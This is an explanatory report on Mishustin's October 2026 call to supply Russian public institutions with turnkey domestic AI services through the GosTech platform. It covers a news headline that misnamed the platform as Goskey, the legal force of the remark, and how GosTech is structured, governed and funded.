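# Mishustin's call for turnkey AI services on Russia's GosTech platform, reported as "Goskey"

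## What Mishustin said, and why the platform was GosTech and not Goskey

On 6 October 2026 Mikhail Mishustin, the prime minister of Russia, said that public institutions across the country should get ready-made Russian AI services through the state platform GosTech. GosTech (Гостех, roughly "state tech") is the government's shared platform for building and running state information systems, the databases and software that public bodies use to carry out their legal duties. The website of Vesti, the state broadcaster's news service, called the platform Goskey in its headline, but Goskey (Госключ) is a different product, a mobile app for signing documents electronically.

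Mishustin was speaking at the plenary session of Digital Solutions (Цифровые решения), an IT forum in Moscow. Its host, the Ministry of Digital Development, Communications and Mass Media (the digital ministry), is responsible for the government's IT policy and runs Gosuslugi, the portal through which people in Russia apply for public services. The forum, in its second year, ran from 6 to 10 October at the National Centre "Russia". According to PRIME's *Мишустин выступил на пленарном заседании форума "Цифровые решения"* (2026), it brings officials, companies and experts together to discuss real uses of digital technology, and Mishustin toured the exhibition before speaking. He headed the Federal Tax Service for ten years, and moved much of its work online, before becoming prime minister in January 2020.

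The speech covered a lot besides AI. Zamakhina (2026), in *Мишустин - о том, какой стала "цифровая" жизнь россиян*, collected its main points for the government newspaper, Rossiyskaya Gazeta, including online marketplaces, mobile networks, the growth of Russian software sales, and the security of Gosuslugi accounts. On AI, the article lists dependence on foreign technology, the use of Russian models in sensitive fields, and fraudsters who imitate people's voices and faces. It does not mention the plan to supply public institutions through GosTech, so at least one reporter in the hall did not treat the plan as one of the day's main stories.

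Zamakhina (2026), in *Мишустин*, reported Mishustin as saying that the countries leading in AI restrict the transfer of their technology and so keep other states dependent on them. He called home-grown AI a question of national competitiveness and "digital sovereignty". He then turned to the state's own use of AI. Nikolaev (2026), in *Современные технологии изменят облик России, считает Мишустин*, quoted him as saying that the large-scale spread of AI also requires "restructuring the state processes themselves". That restructuring included access for public institutions.

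### The wording

Vesti.ru's *Платформа "Госключ" должна предоставлять ИИ-сервисы "под ключ", указал Мишустин*, whose headline wrongly names Goskey, quotes the passage most fully. It paraphrases Mishustin as saying that federal, regional and municipal institutions should have access to AI solutions without having to create their own capacity or look for additional money to pay for it. To do this, he said, it was necessary to use "the capabilities of the GosTech platform" and through it to provide "the best turnkey services, all solutions in one package". He added, "Naturally, they must be domestic."

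Several of these words carry more than they seem to at first.

In Russian law, "institutions" (учреждения) are a type of non-commercial organisation that an owner sets up and funds. They include state schools, hospitals, libraries and museums as well as government offices, and a municipal institution can be a kindergarten. CNews' *Михаил Мишустин* (2026), a report in the Russian IT trade press, switches at one point from "state institutions" to "the authorities" (власти), a much narrower term. The reported remarks don't make clear whether Mishustin had village schools in mind or only the officials who oversee them.

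"Capacity" (мощности) most naturally means computing capacity here, meaning servers, AI chips and the data centre around them. In Nikolaev's slightly broader paraphrase, institutions should not have to create their own solutions, which would spare them the software work too. The promise of "all solutions in one package" fits the broader version, since an institution that received only computing power would still have to find a model, connect it to its records and maintain the result.

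Mishustin was vaguer about money. He said institutions should not have to look for extra funds, but that does not mean the services will be free, and none of the reports has him naming a budget or saying who will pay.

"Turnkey" translates под ключ, literally "under the key", a building-trade phrase for a house that the builder hands over finished. "Domestic" (отечественными) means that Russian developers should make the services, but it leaves open how much of the underlying technology has to be Russian. The answer depends on foundation models, large AI models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. According to CNews, the government will decide when critical infrastructure may use only "sovereign" or "national" foundation models, two categories that Russian policy defines separately.

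### Two platforms in one article

Vesti.ru's headline translates as "Goskey platform should provide turnkey AI services, Mishustin indicated". The article's first sentence repeats that the Goskey platform should supply state institutions and Russian companies with the best domestic AI services. Two short paragraphs later, the article quotes Mishustin naming GosTech. It does not explain the discrepancy and carries no correction.

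Other reporters heard the same passage, so their accounts can be compared. All times are Moscow time, on the afternoon of 6 October.

| Report | Time | Platform | Who would receive the services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vesti.ru, headline and first sentence | 14:17 | Goskey | State institutions and Russian companies |
| Vesti.ru, quotation and paraphrase | 14:17 | GosTech | Federal, regional and municipal institutions |
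| Nikolaev, also for Vesti | 14:17 | None named | Federal, regional and municipal institutions |
| Zamakhina, for Rossiyskaya Gazeta | 14:27 | None named | Federal, regional and municipal institutions |
| CNews | 16:20 | GosTech | Federal, regional and municipal state institutions |

Goskey appears only in Vesti.ru's own introduction to the quotation. CNews, which published its report two hours later, used GosTech in the headline, summary and opening paragraph.

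An official transcript or recording would settle which platform Mishustin named, but no government transcript or video of the session has been found. The digital ministry sent the press a digest of the speech, which CNews published at 14:58 as *Ключевые заявления Михаила Мишустина на «Цифровых решениях»* (2026). Because the digest is a selection of key statements, it can't replace a transcript.

So the case rests on press reports, which may not be wholly independent. Nikolaev credits the news agency RIA Novosti, the forum's general information partner, and the photograph on the Goskey article is also RIA's. Perhaps a single agency feed is the source of several of these accounts. There is no sign that Mishustin himself said "Goskey" by mistake and that editors corrected the quotation but not the headline. That is possible, but CNews would have to have made the same correction. A direct quotation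 is normally more reliable than a journalist's introduction to it, and here a second outlet also supports the quotation.

The word "platform" is a smaller clue that Mishustin meant GosTech. It is part of GosTech's legal name. The government approved the rules for GosTech in December 2022 under the title *Об утверждении Положения о единой цифровой платформе Российской Федерации "ГосТех"* (2022), which calls it the "unified digital platform of the Russian Federation". The digital ministry usually calls Goskey an app or a technology.

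### What Goskey does

Even without the quotation, readers who knew what Goskey does had reason to doubt the headline. Goskey is a free app that gives people an electronic signature and lets them sign documents with it on their phones.

A new user logs in through Gosuslugi with a verified account, which means they have already proved their identity, for instance by showing a passport at a service centre or through their bank. That is enough for the weaker of the two signatures on offer, the "enhanced unqualified" signature. For the stronger one, the "enhanced qualified" signature, the user must also either hold the phone against the chip in a biometric travel passport or rely on biometric data already confirmed in the state's biometric system.

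Setting up the signature then creates two linked keys, which are very large numbers. The signing key must stay secret. The verification key is public, and a certification centre puts it in a certificate with the owner's name so that recipients of a signed document can tell whose key it is. Anyone can use the verification key to check a signature, but computing the signing key from it is infeasible in practice. Goskey restricts use of the signing key. According to the ministry, in the Moskva agency's *Приложение «Госключ» использовали в 1,5 раза чаще с начала года* (2026), only the certificate's owner can use the app, and only from their own device.

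When there is something to sign, Gosuslugi or a company sends the document to the app. The user opens it, reads it and confirms. What follows is a short calculation. Russia's signature standard, GOST R 34.10-2012, works with points on an elliptic curve, a set of points that can be added together by fixed rules. Let $P$ be a public starting point on the curve that returns to zero after $q$ additions, let $d$ be the secret signing key, and let $Q = dP$ be the public verification key. The software first reduces the document to a fixed-length number $e$, its hash, which changes if anyone alters so much as a comma. It then picks a fresh random number $k$, takes the horizontal coordinate of the point $kP$ as $r$, and computes

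$$s = rd + ke \pmod q.$$

The pair $(r, s)$ is the signature. To check it, the recipient hashes the document again and computes $e^{-1}(sP - rQ)$. If the document is unchanged and the signature came from the right key, the terms containing $d$ cancel, the result is $kP$, and its horizontal coordinate matches $r$. If someone has edited the document, $e$ is different and the match fails. The recipient never needs to see $d$. In the shorter version of the standard, the signature is 64 bytes long.

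Its legal force comes from Federal Law No. 63-FZ of 2011, on electronic signatures. A document with a qualified signature has the same standing as a paper one signed by hand, unless the law requires paper. An unqualified signature has that standing only if legislation or an agreement between the parties provides for it. According to the ministry's figures, people use the qualified signature mostly for public service applications, home purchases from developers through a bank, business registration papers, and documents they send to themselves to sign. They use the unqualified one for service applications too, and for phone contracts, staff paperwork, applications to private pension funds and claims under compulsory car insurance.

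In June 2026 the ministry said Goskey had over 40 million users, a figure that ComNews' *"Госключ" используют более 40 млн человек* (2026) also reported. That is about a third of the 120 million people who, by Mishustin's count, use Gosuslugi. They had signed more than 55 million documents since the app began, or between one and two each on average, so most of them probably use it only occasionally. But since January people had used the app one and a half times as often as in the same period of 2025, and the qualified signature twice as often. More than 640 public services accept Goskey, and over 4,000 companies have built it into their procedures. Since 1 September 2026 everyone involved in road haulage and other goods transport has had to issue transport documents electronically, and Goskey is one way to sign them, as CNews' *Подписывать электронные перевозочные документы можно «Госключом»*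 (2026) reported.

### Could a signature app supply AI services?

Goskey, the platform named in the headline, would be poorly suited to supplying a regional hospital with AI. The hospital might want a tool that drafts discharge summaries from patient records. That would require a large model running on powerful chips, a secure connection to the hospital's record system, accounts for perhaps several hundred staff with different access rights, and a log of who asked for what. Goskey was made for one person using one phone, and its central operation takes in a finished document and returns a few dozen bytes.

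Phone apps often deliver AI services, but the models generally run on servers elsewhere. If Goskey delivered AI services this way, the government would still need a platform behind it to host the models and connect them to state data. Mishustin said institutions should not have to build that capacity for themselves. The 4,000 companies that have integrated Goskey use it to get signatures from customers and employees, and do not run their own software on it.

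AI and Goskey could be combined in more modest ways. An AI feature inside Goskey could explain a contract in plain language before the user signs it, or an official could use Goskey to sign a letter that an AI service had drafted. Both seem feasible, but in both the app would be used at the end of the process, when a person takes responsibility for a document. Neither would equip a ministry or a town hall with AI. GosTech, by contrast, exists so that public bodies can build and run their systems on shared components. AI services for institutions fit that purpose, however well or badly GosTech fulfills it.

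Goskey most likely got into the headline through confusion over the Russian word for key, ключ. Госключ means "state key", and turnkey is под ключ. Mishustin said Гостех and под ключ in the same sentence, and someone writing quickly could easily have combined them into Госключ, the name of an app that some 40 million people use. The timing is consistent with hurried writing, since RIA Novosti published its first item from the speech at 14:08 and Vesti.ru's article is timed 14:17. This explanation is inferred from the wording and the timing, and Vesti.ru has not said how the mistake came about.

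### Companies as recipients

The same first sentence also describes the platform as supplying "Russian companies" along with state institutions, but the rest of the article does not support this. The paraphrase that follows and every other account of the passage name only public institutions as recipients. Companies are mentioned only in Vesti.ru's closing line, where Mishustin calls on them to take a more active part in "this work".

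It is not obvious what work he meant. He may have been inviting Russian developers to offer their products through GosTech, which would make companies the suppliers. But other reports suggest that the line shortens a separate appeal. In RIA Novosti's *Мишустин рассказал о стимулировании спроса на отечественный ИИ* (2026), he stresses that companies should move to domestic AI more actively, with a transition period to prepare. Zamakhina reports that he urged companies outside the sensitive fields to make the move on their own, adding that "the choice remains with them". On that account, companies are customers who buy for themselves in the ordinary market.

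Either way, nothing he is reported to have said offers private firms AI services from the state platform. The distinction matters because a state platform that also supplied businesses would compete with Russian cloud and AI companies for clients. Mishustin told the same session that new purchasing rules should create lasting demand for domestic AI services while preserving competition between market participants. A plan to serve the whole economy from GosTech would be hard to reconcile with that, and the only evidence of such a plan is the sentence that misidentified the platform as Goskey.

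## Whether the statement was an order

On present evidence, Mishustin's statement about GosTech was a remark in a speech, not an order. It showed officials what he wanted but created no legal duty for anyone. A legal duty may still follow, because Russian prime ministers often turn points from a speech into written instructions some weeks later.

### Remark, instruction, directive, decree

A remark is not binding, but it can still have an effect, because ministries want to please the head of government and may start drafting proposals before he asks for them. However, the government can publish only a transcript of the remark, and it has nobody to discipline if nothing happens.

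An instruction (поручение) is a binding task given to named bodies or officials, usually with a deadline. The prime minister may sign a list of instructions after a conference, or give one orally at a meeting, where staff enter it in the minutes. The government has no general duty to publish its instructions, and the public mostly learns of them from news items on the government's website. Interfax's *Mishustin requests measures to expand use of loans* (2026) was based on one such item, about the instructions from a session on intellectual property. Under the government's rules of procedure, the body named first coordinates the work, and an instruction without a date is due a month after signing. The government's staff office tracks whether instructions are carried out. An official who fails to carry one out must explain why and risks a reprimand or, at worst, dismissal.

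A directive (распоряжение) is a formal act of the government, signed by the prime minister, on a single or operational matter such as the membership of a committee. Article 115 of the constitution makes directives binding throughout Russia, but in practice each one obliges the bodies it assigns tasks to. The government publishes all but secret directives on the official portal for legal acts. An official who ignores a directive faces much the same discipline as one who ignores an instruction, and state auditors can also look into the matter if money is involved. The Digital Solutions forum seems to be based on a directive. According to Vesti.ru's *Кабмин поручил проводить IT-форум "Цифровые решения" ежегодно* (2025), the government posted a document on the portal accepting the digital ministry's proposal for a yearly forum.

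A decree (постановление) sets general rules that bind everyone they cover, including regions, companies and private individuals. Decree No. 176 of 21 February 2026, which amends the state programme for managing public finances, uses the standard formula "The Government of the Russian Federation decrees". Under Article 15 of the constitution, nobody can apply rules that affect people's rights and duties until the government has officially published them. Courts can enforce a decree or strike it down, but only a statute can set a fine for breaking it.

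The way the government sets up committees shows the difference. It set the standing rules of its commission on digital development by decree (No. 1065, in 2018) and named the members of its AI subcommittee by directive in 2026. GosTech's rules are also set by decree, so a general duty to take AI services from the platform would most naturally come as an amendment to that decree or as a law. The government sent parliament a bill on GosTech in November 2025, almost a year before the speech.

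Even a signed instruction would apply to only some of the institutions Mishustin mentioned. He can give orders to federal ministries, which control federal hospitals and universities. Regions have their own powers and budgets, and Article 12 of the constitution places local self-government outside the system of state authorities. To bring a municipal kindergarten onto GosTech, the government would need a law, the cooperation of the region and the town, or conditions attached to federal money. Such conditions have a precedent in AI policy, though for businesses. In January 2023, President Vladimir Putin approved a list of instructions, *Перечень поручений по итогам конференции "Путешествие в мир искусственного интеллекта"* (2023), requiring the government to make the use of modern technology, including AI, compulsory for businesses that receive federal subsidies.

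### The verbs and the missing addressee

The verb in Vesti.ru's headline, указал, can mean either "pointed out" or "directed". Russian journalists also use it simply to introduce a quotation. Zamakhina (2026), in *"Госуслуги", кибермошенники и искусственный интеллект*, used it for Mishustin's comment that citizens need to hear about AI-generated fakes, which doesn't read as an order to anyone in particular. A reader could still easily take the headline verb as an order, because it shares a root with указ, the word for a presidential decree. The body of the Vesti.ru article uses the neutral заявил, "stated".

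Reporters' verbs are a weak guide to a statement's legal force. Mishustin also spoke about protecting accounts on Gosuslugi, and RIA Novosti published two items on that passage within seven minutes. It reported at 14:05 that he had "instructed" the digital ministry (*Мишустин поручил Минцифры проработать условия для входа на "Госуслуги"*) and at 14:12 that he had "urged" it (*Мишустин призвал усилить защиту учетных записей на "Госуслугах"*). CNews opened its GosTech report by saying that institutions "will get" access, though nothing in the words it attributes to Mishustin supports so firm a promise.

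The grammar of the quotations is better evidence. The GosTech sentence uses надо ("it is necessary to"), which needs no subject in Russian. A speaker can say whose job it is by adding the person or body in the dative case. Mishustin did so when he turned to Gosuslugi. Feshchuk (2026), in *Минцифры поручено усилить защиту учетных записей на "Госуслугах"*, quotes him as saying that "the Ministry of Digital Development, of course, needs to strengthen" the protection of accounts. That is close to an oral assignment, and most of the press treated it as one. The GosTech sentence has no such addressee, and no deadline or budget. Zamakhina, who heard both passages, wrote that Mishustin "instructed" the ministry on accounts but only "warned" that the spread of AI would require changes in how the state works.

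An instruction can do without a date, given the one-month default, but it can't do without someone to carry it out.

### The August instructions

Two months earlier, Mishustin had issued real instructions on AI, which look quite different from this statement. They followed Digital Industry of Industrial Russia (CIPR, from its Russian initials), a conference at the end of May 2026. Goncharuk (2026) reported the two AI items in *Российским ИИ-решениям могут дать приоритет при госзакупках*, published by Rossiyskaya Gazeta on 8 August. The trade publisher Open Systems gave a longer list in *Российским ИИ-решениям отдадут приоритет при госзакупках* (2026).

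| Who must act | Task | Deadline in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital ministry and the Russian Fund for the Development of Information Technologies | Report on major projects to introduce Russian digital products at industrial sites | 1 September |
| Heads of regions | Work on wider use of regional tax relief for IT companies | 1 December |
| Digital and finance ministries | Report on legal changes that would give domestic AI priority in state purchasing | 15 December |
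| Industry and digital ministries | Finish and approve the rules for moving critical infrastructure to Russian software | 15 December |
| Industry and digital ministries | Collect feedback on shared data models and exchange standards for industry | 15 December |
| Not named in either report | Propose a list of necessary and promising AI services for each key sector | 25 December |

Most of these items require only a report or a proposal, with the policy to be decided later. The two ministries could meet the purchasing deadline by submitting a report that advises against giving domestic AI priority. An instruction on GosTech would probably also start with the digital ministry working out what AI services the platform could offer and at what cost.

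Open Systems counts the regional tax relief among the instructions, while a Vesti.ru headline from the same weekend described Mishustin as "recommending" it to the regions. The milder verb fits, since the regions decide whether to grant the relief.

The item due on 25 December is closest to what Mishustin described in October. A list of AI services for each sector would be a sensible first step towards a GosTech catalogue, and sectors such as health and education consist largely of public institutions. But the instruction was issued before the speech, and neither report of the instruction mentions GosTech.

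### What has followed the speech

A search of press coverage up to early December 2026 found no list of instructions from the October forum. How strongly this suggests that the statement was not an order depends on how long such lists usually take to appear.

| Event | Instructions approved or reported | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| AI conference with Putin, 23–24 November 2022 | 29 January 2023 | About nine weeks |
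| Digital Solutions forum, 12–15 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | About four weeks |
| CIPR, end of May 2026 | 8 August 2026 | About ten weeks |
| Mishustin's session on digital platforms, 2 June 2026 | 23 June 2026 | Three weeks |

The closest precedent is the first Digital Solutions forum. *Mishustin Ordered to Update the Strategy* (Business Magazine, 2025) reports that after that forum, Mishustin told the government to update its telecommunications strategy by 25 March 2026. He assigned the work to three ministries, the antimonopoly service, the security service and a non-profit organisation. If instructions from the 2026 forum had followed as quickly, they would have appeared in early November. If they take as long as those from CIPR, they will appear in the second half of December. Eight weeks without reported instructions is therefore some evidence against a quick follow-up, but it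 doesn't show that Mishustin has dropped the idea. A list of instructions may also exist without having attracted much attention. Business Magazine's report covers only one item, on telecommunications, and a short item on GosTech could easily go unreported.

Funding for AI services on GosTech would be another sign that the government was acting on the speech, but it is not established whether the 2027–2029 federal budget includes any. No GosTech document offering such services in response to the speech has come to light either. A budget line would have to mention AI services specifically to count as a result of the speech, because GosTech was a priority well before October. AK&M's *Dmitry Grigorenko* (2026) reported that Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko listed the platform in March among the government's main digital projects for the year, along with electronic public services and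 the MAX messenger.

### The draft national plan

The most important document to appear since the speech is a draft national plan for introducing AI. It goes back to an AI conference on 19 November 2025, almost a year before the speech. Putin instructed the government and the heads of regions there to draw up a plan for generative AI, with parts for individual industries and regions, according to *Establishment of a headquarters in Russia to lead the AI industry* (2025), a note by the Russian law firm KKMP. He wanted AI products in use in all key industries by 2030. Under the national AI strategy, AI was already meant to contribute more than 11 trillion roubles to GDP by then.

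Putin also spoke at a conference, but he named who was to do the work, and the government began it. In June 2026 Grigorenko said the national plan for adopting AI was in preparation. Moskva 24's *Правительство России подготовило проект национального плана внедрения ИИ* (2026) reported on 24 November that the government had a draft ready.

That description concerns the economy. It is not established what the draft requires of public bodies or whether it names GosTech, so the draft isn't yet evidence that Mishustin's idea has become policy. There are reasons to expect the draft to cover public bodies. Putin asked for regional parts, and regional governments run much of Russia's health care and schooling. He also wanted how fast regions adopt AI to count most in their annual digital ranking, which would give governors a motive to take ready-made services if GosTech had them. But a plan could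 set ambitious targets for hospitals and still let each region choose its supplier.

### Who could enforce it

If Mishustin turns the remark into an instruction, the government already has people and procedures to follow it up. On 6 March 2026 he signed Directive No. 435-r, which approved the members of a government subcommittee on developing and introducing AI. KKMP's *The Russian government has established a subcommittee* (2026) describes three levels. A presidential commission is at the top, the subcommittee handles practical coordination inside the government, and task forces under the regional heads collect proposals and pass them up.

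Grigorenko, who chairs the subcommittee, is also the government's chief of staff, so he runs the office that checks whether ministries have carried out their instructions. The subcommittee's members include the ministers of health, education, energy and digital development, and representatives of the finance ministry and the security service. It covers AI in public administration, criteria for Russian models and plans for data centres, which make up most of what a GosTech AI service would need. Municipalities have no representatives of their own in KKMP's list and would have to work through the regional task forces.

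In June Grigorenko told a commission of the State Council, which advises the president, that the government also had nearly 200 numerical targets for introducing AI in 13 key sectors in 2026. They apply to 20 federal executive bodies, or about ten targets each. IIS (2026), a Russian institute that studies the information society, reported from the meeting that the agencies enter their progress at each milestone in a federal information system. The government's Analytical Center and a second expert center then verify the entries.

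Outside checks make this stronger than self-reporting, but it is much easier to verify that a ministry launched an AI tool on time than that the tool helped anyone. Grigorenko's reported remarks don't mention a penalty for missing a target. The targets also don't apply directly to regional and municipal institutions, which make up two of the three groups in Mishustin's speech. Mishustin could add a GosTech target for the 20 federal bodies fairly quickly, but he would depend on the governors for everyone else.

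A strategy for digital platforms, due by early February 2027, could have a wider reach. ComNews' *Правительство РФ разработает стратегию развития цифровых платформ до февраля 2027 г* (2026) reported that Mishustin had assigned it to 11 federal ministries and the Russian Export Centre, with the economic development and digital ministries as coordinators. The strategy must cover platforms with state participation and set requirements for their architecture, data, security and use of AI. Separately, the Higher School of Economics, the statistics service and other bodies must report every year on how much people use digital platforms and what the platforms contribute to the economy. The first report was due on 1 December 2026.

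GosTech may or may not fall within the strategy. As a state platform, it would be well suited to requirements for a standard architecture. But the session that led to the strategy dealt largely with services that ordinary people use, such as online marketplaces, instant bank payments and Gosuslugi, while GosTech serves public bodies. In June the online retailer Wildberries & Russ told ComNews that it was too early to estimate costs because nobody had defined the requirements. If the ministries do include GosTech, the section on AI would be a natural place to settle what Mishustin left open in October, starting with which body must provide the services.

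## How GosTech works and what has been built on it

The digital ministry would run the platform for any AI services GosTech came to supply, because the 2022 decree that regulates GosTech makes the ministry its operator, responsible for keeping the shared parts working. The decree defines GosTech as a "digital ecosystem" for creating, developing and operating state information systems. The ecosystem includes shared hardware and software, a catalogue of digital products, and the legal and technical rules that all its users must follow. An agency that joins GosTech therefore rents servers and also agrees to design, test and document its system in a set way.

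The definition of GosTech excludes users' own computers, local servers, communication lines and premises, which users have to provide and protect. Joining the platform would not speed up a rural clinic's slow internet connection.

In principle, public institutions could use GosTech well before Mishustin's speech. Under the decree as amended in April 2024, federal ministries, state social funds and regional executive bodies must follow GosTech's rules when they build systems on the platform. Local councils, and legal entities that are not state bodies, may choose whether to run their systems on it. A public hospital is a separate legal entity, so it seems to qualify. But GosTech was set up for organisations that want to build an information system, and few hospitals or schools have the developers for that.

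### GosTech, Gosuslugi and the state cloud

Most people in Russia never see GosTech directly. If the agriculture ministry, which is one of its users, wanted a new system for paying subsidies to farmers, it would use GosTech to build and run that system. A farmer would fill in the application on Gosuslugi, which would send it to the subsidy system over the government's data exchange network. An official would then check the application in the subsidy system and approve the payment.

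The subsidy system would run on servers in a data centre, possibly supplied through GEOP (ГЕОП, the "state unified cloud platform"). GEOP lets agencies rent computing power and storage instead of buying their own. The government began moving agencies' systems to it in an experiment in 2019.

GEOP and GosTech overlap, but an agency can use one without the other. It could move twenty-year-old software to GEOP's servers almost unchanged, and the software would still not be a GosTech system. GosTech also does not have to run on GEOP. The decree mentions GEOP as one way for the operator to supply computing, and it requires GosTech to support systems on infrastructure from several suppliers.

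### The layers

The lowest layer, which the decree calls infrastructure services, consists of servers, storage, networks, security equipment and the software that manages them. Two techniques let many agencies share this equipment. Virtualisation divides one physical server into several that behave like separate machines. Containers package a program with everything it needs to run, so that it works the same way on any server. These techniques also let GosTech give a system more computing power when it needs it. If many farmers applied just before a deadline, the subsidy system could run extra copies of the program that receives applications and shut them down the next morning.

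The "basic services" sit above the infrastructure and are the software that nearly every state system needs. They include databases, user accounts, activity logs, performance measurements and message queues. A message queue holds data until the receiving program is ready for it. If the program that calculates subsidies failed for ten minutes, new applications would wait in the queue instead of disappearing.

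The decree requires GosTech systems to be built from microservices, small programs that developers can change separately. This makes it easier to replace one part or run more copies of it, but it also creates more connections that can fail. A small register with a few hundred users might be simpler and cheaper as a single program.

GosTech also supplies the tools for writing the software, as an automated "pipeline". When a developer submits a code change, the pipeline records the new version and assembles the program. It then scans the source code for errors, probes the running program for security holes, and tests the system under heavy use. If the change passes, the pipeline installs it. Commercial software companies have worked this way for years. For state systems, this means that new contractors don't have to set up their own tools and can see what the previous contractor did.

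GosTech also includes components that many systems reuse. The most familiar is the Unified Identification and Authentication System, the login used on Gosuslugi. When a farmer opened the subsidy system, it would send the farmer's browser to the login system, which would check the password and a second factor such as a code, then send back confirmation of the farmer's identity. The subsidy system would never handle the password, and its developers would not have to write their own identity checks.

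Data exchange works similarly. The subsidy system could query the land registry to check whether the farmer owned a certain field, and the registry would return the answer in an agreed format. Agreeing on the format is often the hard part. A commentator on the new GosTech law, quoted by ComNews, said the biggest problems in large state and corporate systems appear when somebody has to link them. Each system stores data in its own way, developers connect them by hand, and support depends on the contractor that did the work.

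The newest components deal with this problem. In August 2026, the business newspaper Vedomosti reported in *Из чего соберут государственные IT-решения на «Гостехе»* on services to simplify data exchange between GosTech and other information systems. These services matter because most of the records an agency needs are likely to stay outside GosTech for years. They would also matter for AI, since a model without access to an institution's records can do little more than a public chatbot.

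The decree also has a category of "additional services" for software and equipment that only some users need. These appear in the same catalogue, Gosmarket, where agencies can search for products, try them and generate a draft purchase specification. Private companies can offer products there, and the decree promises them access without discrimination.

The top layer is the finished state system, such as the farmers' subsidy system. The Russian Federation owns the rights to software written for a federal system, and a region owns the rights to software written for a regional one, unless other legislation provides otherwise. The decree keeps this software legally and technically separate from the basic services, probably so that the suppliers of those services keep their own rights. An agency that left GosTech could therefore take its software, but would have to replace the database, the queues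 and everything else the software relied on.

### One agency, from application to launch

To get its subsidy system onto GosTech, the agriculture ministry would first write a business case, for which the platform has a tool. The digital ministry would then assess whether building the system on GosTech made economic or technical sense, as part of its existing review of federal IT spending. The presidium, a smaller group within the government commission on digital development, approves the overall plan of systems for the platform.

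An interdepartmental working group gives an opinion on the system's architecture, meaning its main parts and how they connect. The Federal Security Service and the federal agency for technical information protection must agree to the security requirements.

A weakness of this procedure is that the digital ministry both runs GosTech and judges which systems belong there. If the government measures the ministry's success by the number of systems on the platform, the ministry has a reason to judge that more systems belong on it. The presidium's approval provides some check, but the presidium also coordinates GosTech's development.

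The agriculture ministry would normally build the system itself, using a team of its own staff and a contractor hired under the ordinary public purchasing law. It would also have to make sure the team learned to use GosTech. Alternatively, the two ministries could issue a joint legal act making the digital ministry the "technical customer". The agriculture ministry would then decide what the system had to do, while the digital ministry would handle the technical work and pass on the rights to the software afterwards. This is the closest thing in the existing rules to a turnkey service, although it still produces a custom system for one agency.

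Before launch, the operator checks the documents against GosTech's architectural rules, looks for known weaknesses in the code, and verifies that the team has reused standard components where it should. GosTech can save developers work, but agencies must still follow the general rules for launching state information systems, which date from 2015.

Once the system is running, the operator protects the shared layers and watches for attacks across the whole platform, while the agency protects its own application and its users' computers. If an attacker used a mistake in the subsidy form to read other farmers' applications, the operator might detect the attack and would have to report it to the national centre for computer incidents. The agriculture ministry would have to get the form fixed. This responsibility could be a serious problem for a small institution without programmers.

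The costs are divided in much the same way.

| Part | Who keeps it running | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure and basic services for state systems | Digital ministry | Digital ministry, from the federal budget |
| Additional services | The supplier | The agency or region that uses them |
| A federal agency's own system | The agency | The agency, from its federal funds |
| A region's own system | The region | The regional budget |
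| Users' computers and connections | The user | The user |

The digital ministry, as an exception, pays from its own allocation for work on which it acts as technical customer. Outside money, for instance from a public-private partnership, can also cover some costs if other organisations build or run the system.

The decree also sets out a principle of paying for actual use, with unit prices for infrastructure and basic services. The digital ministry pays for these, but even when no agency receives a bill, the prices help officials work out what a system costs and see which agencies are using far more than they need.

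These rules partly meet Mishustin's wish that institutions should not have to look for extra money, because the shared layers already have central funding. But an AI service would probably count as an additional service, which the user pays for, unless the government added it to the basic ones. The funding clauses also cover only federal and regional state systems. A town may use GosTech, but the rules do not provide for anyone else to pay for its systems. The April 2024 text names the Digital Economy national programme, which ended that year, as the source of the ministry's money, so the government may since have changed the details.

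### From experiment to law

GosTech began as an experiment with Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. It was built on Platform V, software that SberTech, a Sberbank subsidiary, had developed for the bank's own digital services. Platform V was a reasonable starting point because the bank already had to handle huge numbers of transactions without losing any. The choice also gave one company an early lead in a market that the state was about to create.

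Ekaterina Osipchuk and Mariya Varenik gave the dates of the experiment in a Moscow State University lecture on the legal regulation of GosTech. Osipchuk was then deputy director of State Technologies, a federal institution that helps the digital ministry with the platform. The institution is also known as GosTech, so a headline about "GosTech" may refer to either the institution or the platform. The ministry still operates the platform, though the decree allows it to hand that role to an institution under its control.

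| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 October 2020 | Government decree providing for the experiment |
| 1 November 2020 to 31 December 2022 | The experiment |
| 30 November 2022 | Rules for Gosmarket and for the system that manages the platform |
| 16 December 2022 | Decree regulating GosTech, in force from 1 January 2023 |
| 31 March 2023 | Presidential decree on state systems that use GosTech |
| 26 May 2026 | The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passes the GosTech law |
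| 10 June 2026 | Putin signs the law |
| 1 September 2027 | The law takes effect |

The permanent rules took effect the day after the experiment ended, leaving the government no time in between to review the results publicly. A draft of the rules was circulating by October 2022. ICT.Moscow's *Regulation of GosTech Platform Developed* (2022) reported that, according to the draft's explanatory note, standard solutions and standardised ways of working would shorten development times.

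Law No. 166-FZ of June 2026 concerns a "technological platform for the creation, development and operation of information systems". Its title does not mention GosTech, but PRIME reported that the existing GosTech will automatically count as the platform under the law. According to CNews' *Мониторинг законодательства в области информационных технологий и телекоммуникаций за июнь 2026 года* (2026), the law covers state, municipal and other information systems, as well as "other technological support" for the platform's participants. That last phrase is broad and could be useful for AI services, since a hospital might want help with discharge summaries without creating a new information system.

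Before the law, GosTech operated under a presidential decree and 38 pages of government rules. Alexander Charkin, a lawyer at the firm EBR, told ComNews that the law gives GosTech a full statutory basis in place of decrees. He added that the government has yet to write most of the detail, including requirements for components and the parties' liability. Alexei Mironov, a specialist at the software company Stakhanovets, described the earlier period to ComNews as a pilot without a clear legal basis, in which agencies joined voluntarily and the ministry's powers were poorly defined. The decree and rules make that description an overstatement.

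Two of the law's provisions could affect Mishustin's plan directly. The first sets out who may join. Federal, regional and local authorities can take part, but PRIME and Open Systems report that commercial and non-commercial organisations will need a decision from a government commission, while ComNews reports that the digital ministry will admit them. These organisations could include hospitals and schools, which might then need permission that the 2022 decree does not require. They may be able to avoid this by using systems that belong to the health or education authority above them. Open Systems describes GosTech as a base for authorities and the organisations under them, which suggests that they are meant to join this way.

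The other provision requires anyone who owns a component of the platform to be a Russian legal entity controlled by the state, a region, a municipality or a Russian citizen. Sberbank should qualify, since the state owns just over half of it. Sole traders apparently will not, although the 2022 decree accepts them as suppliers. The rule restricts who can own a component, so on its face it does not exclude a Russian company whose product includes foreign open-source code.

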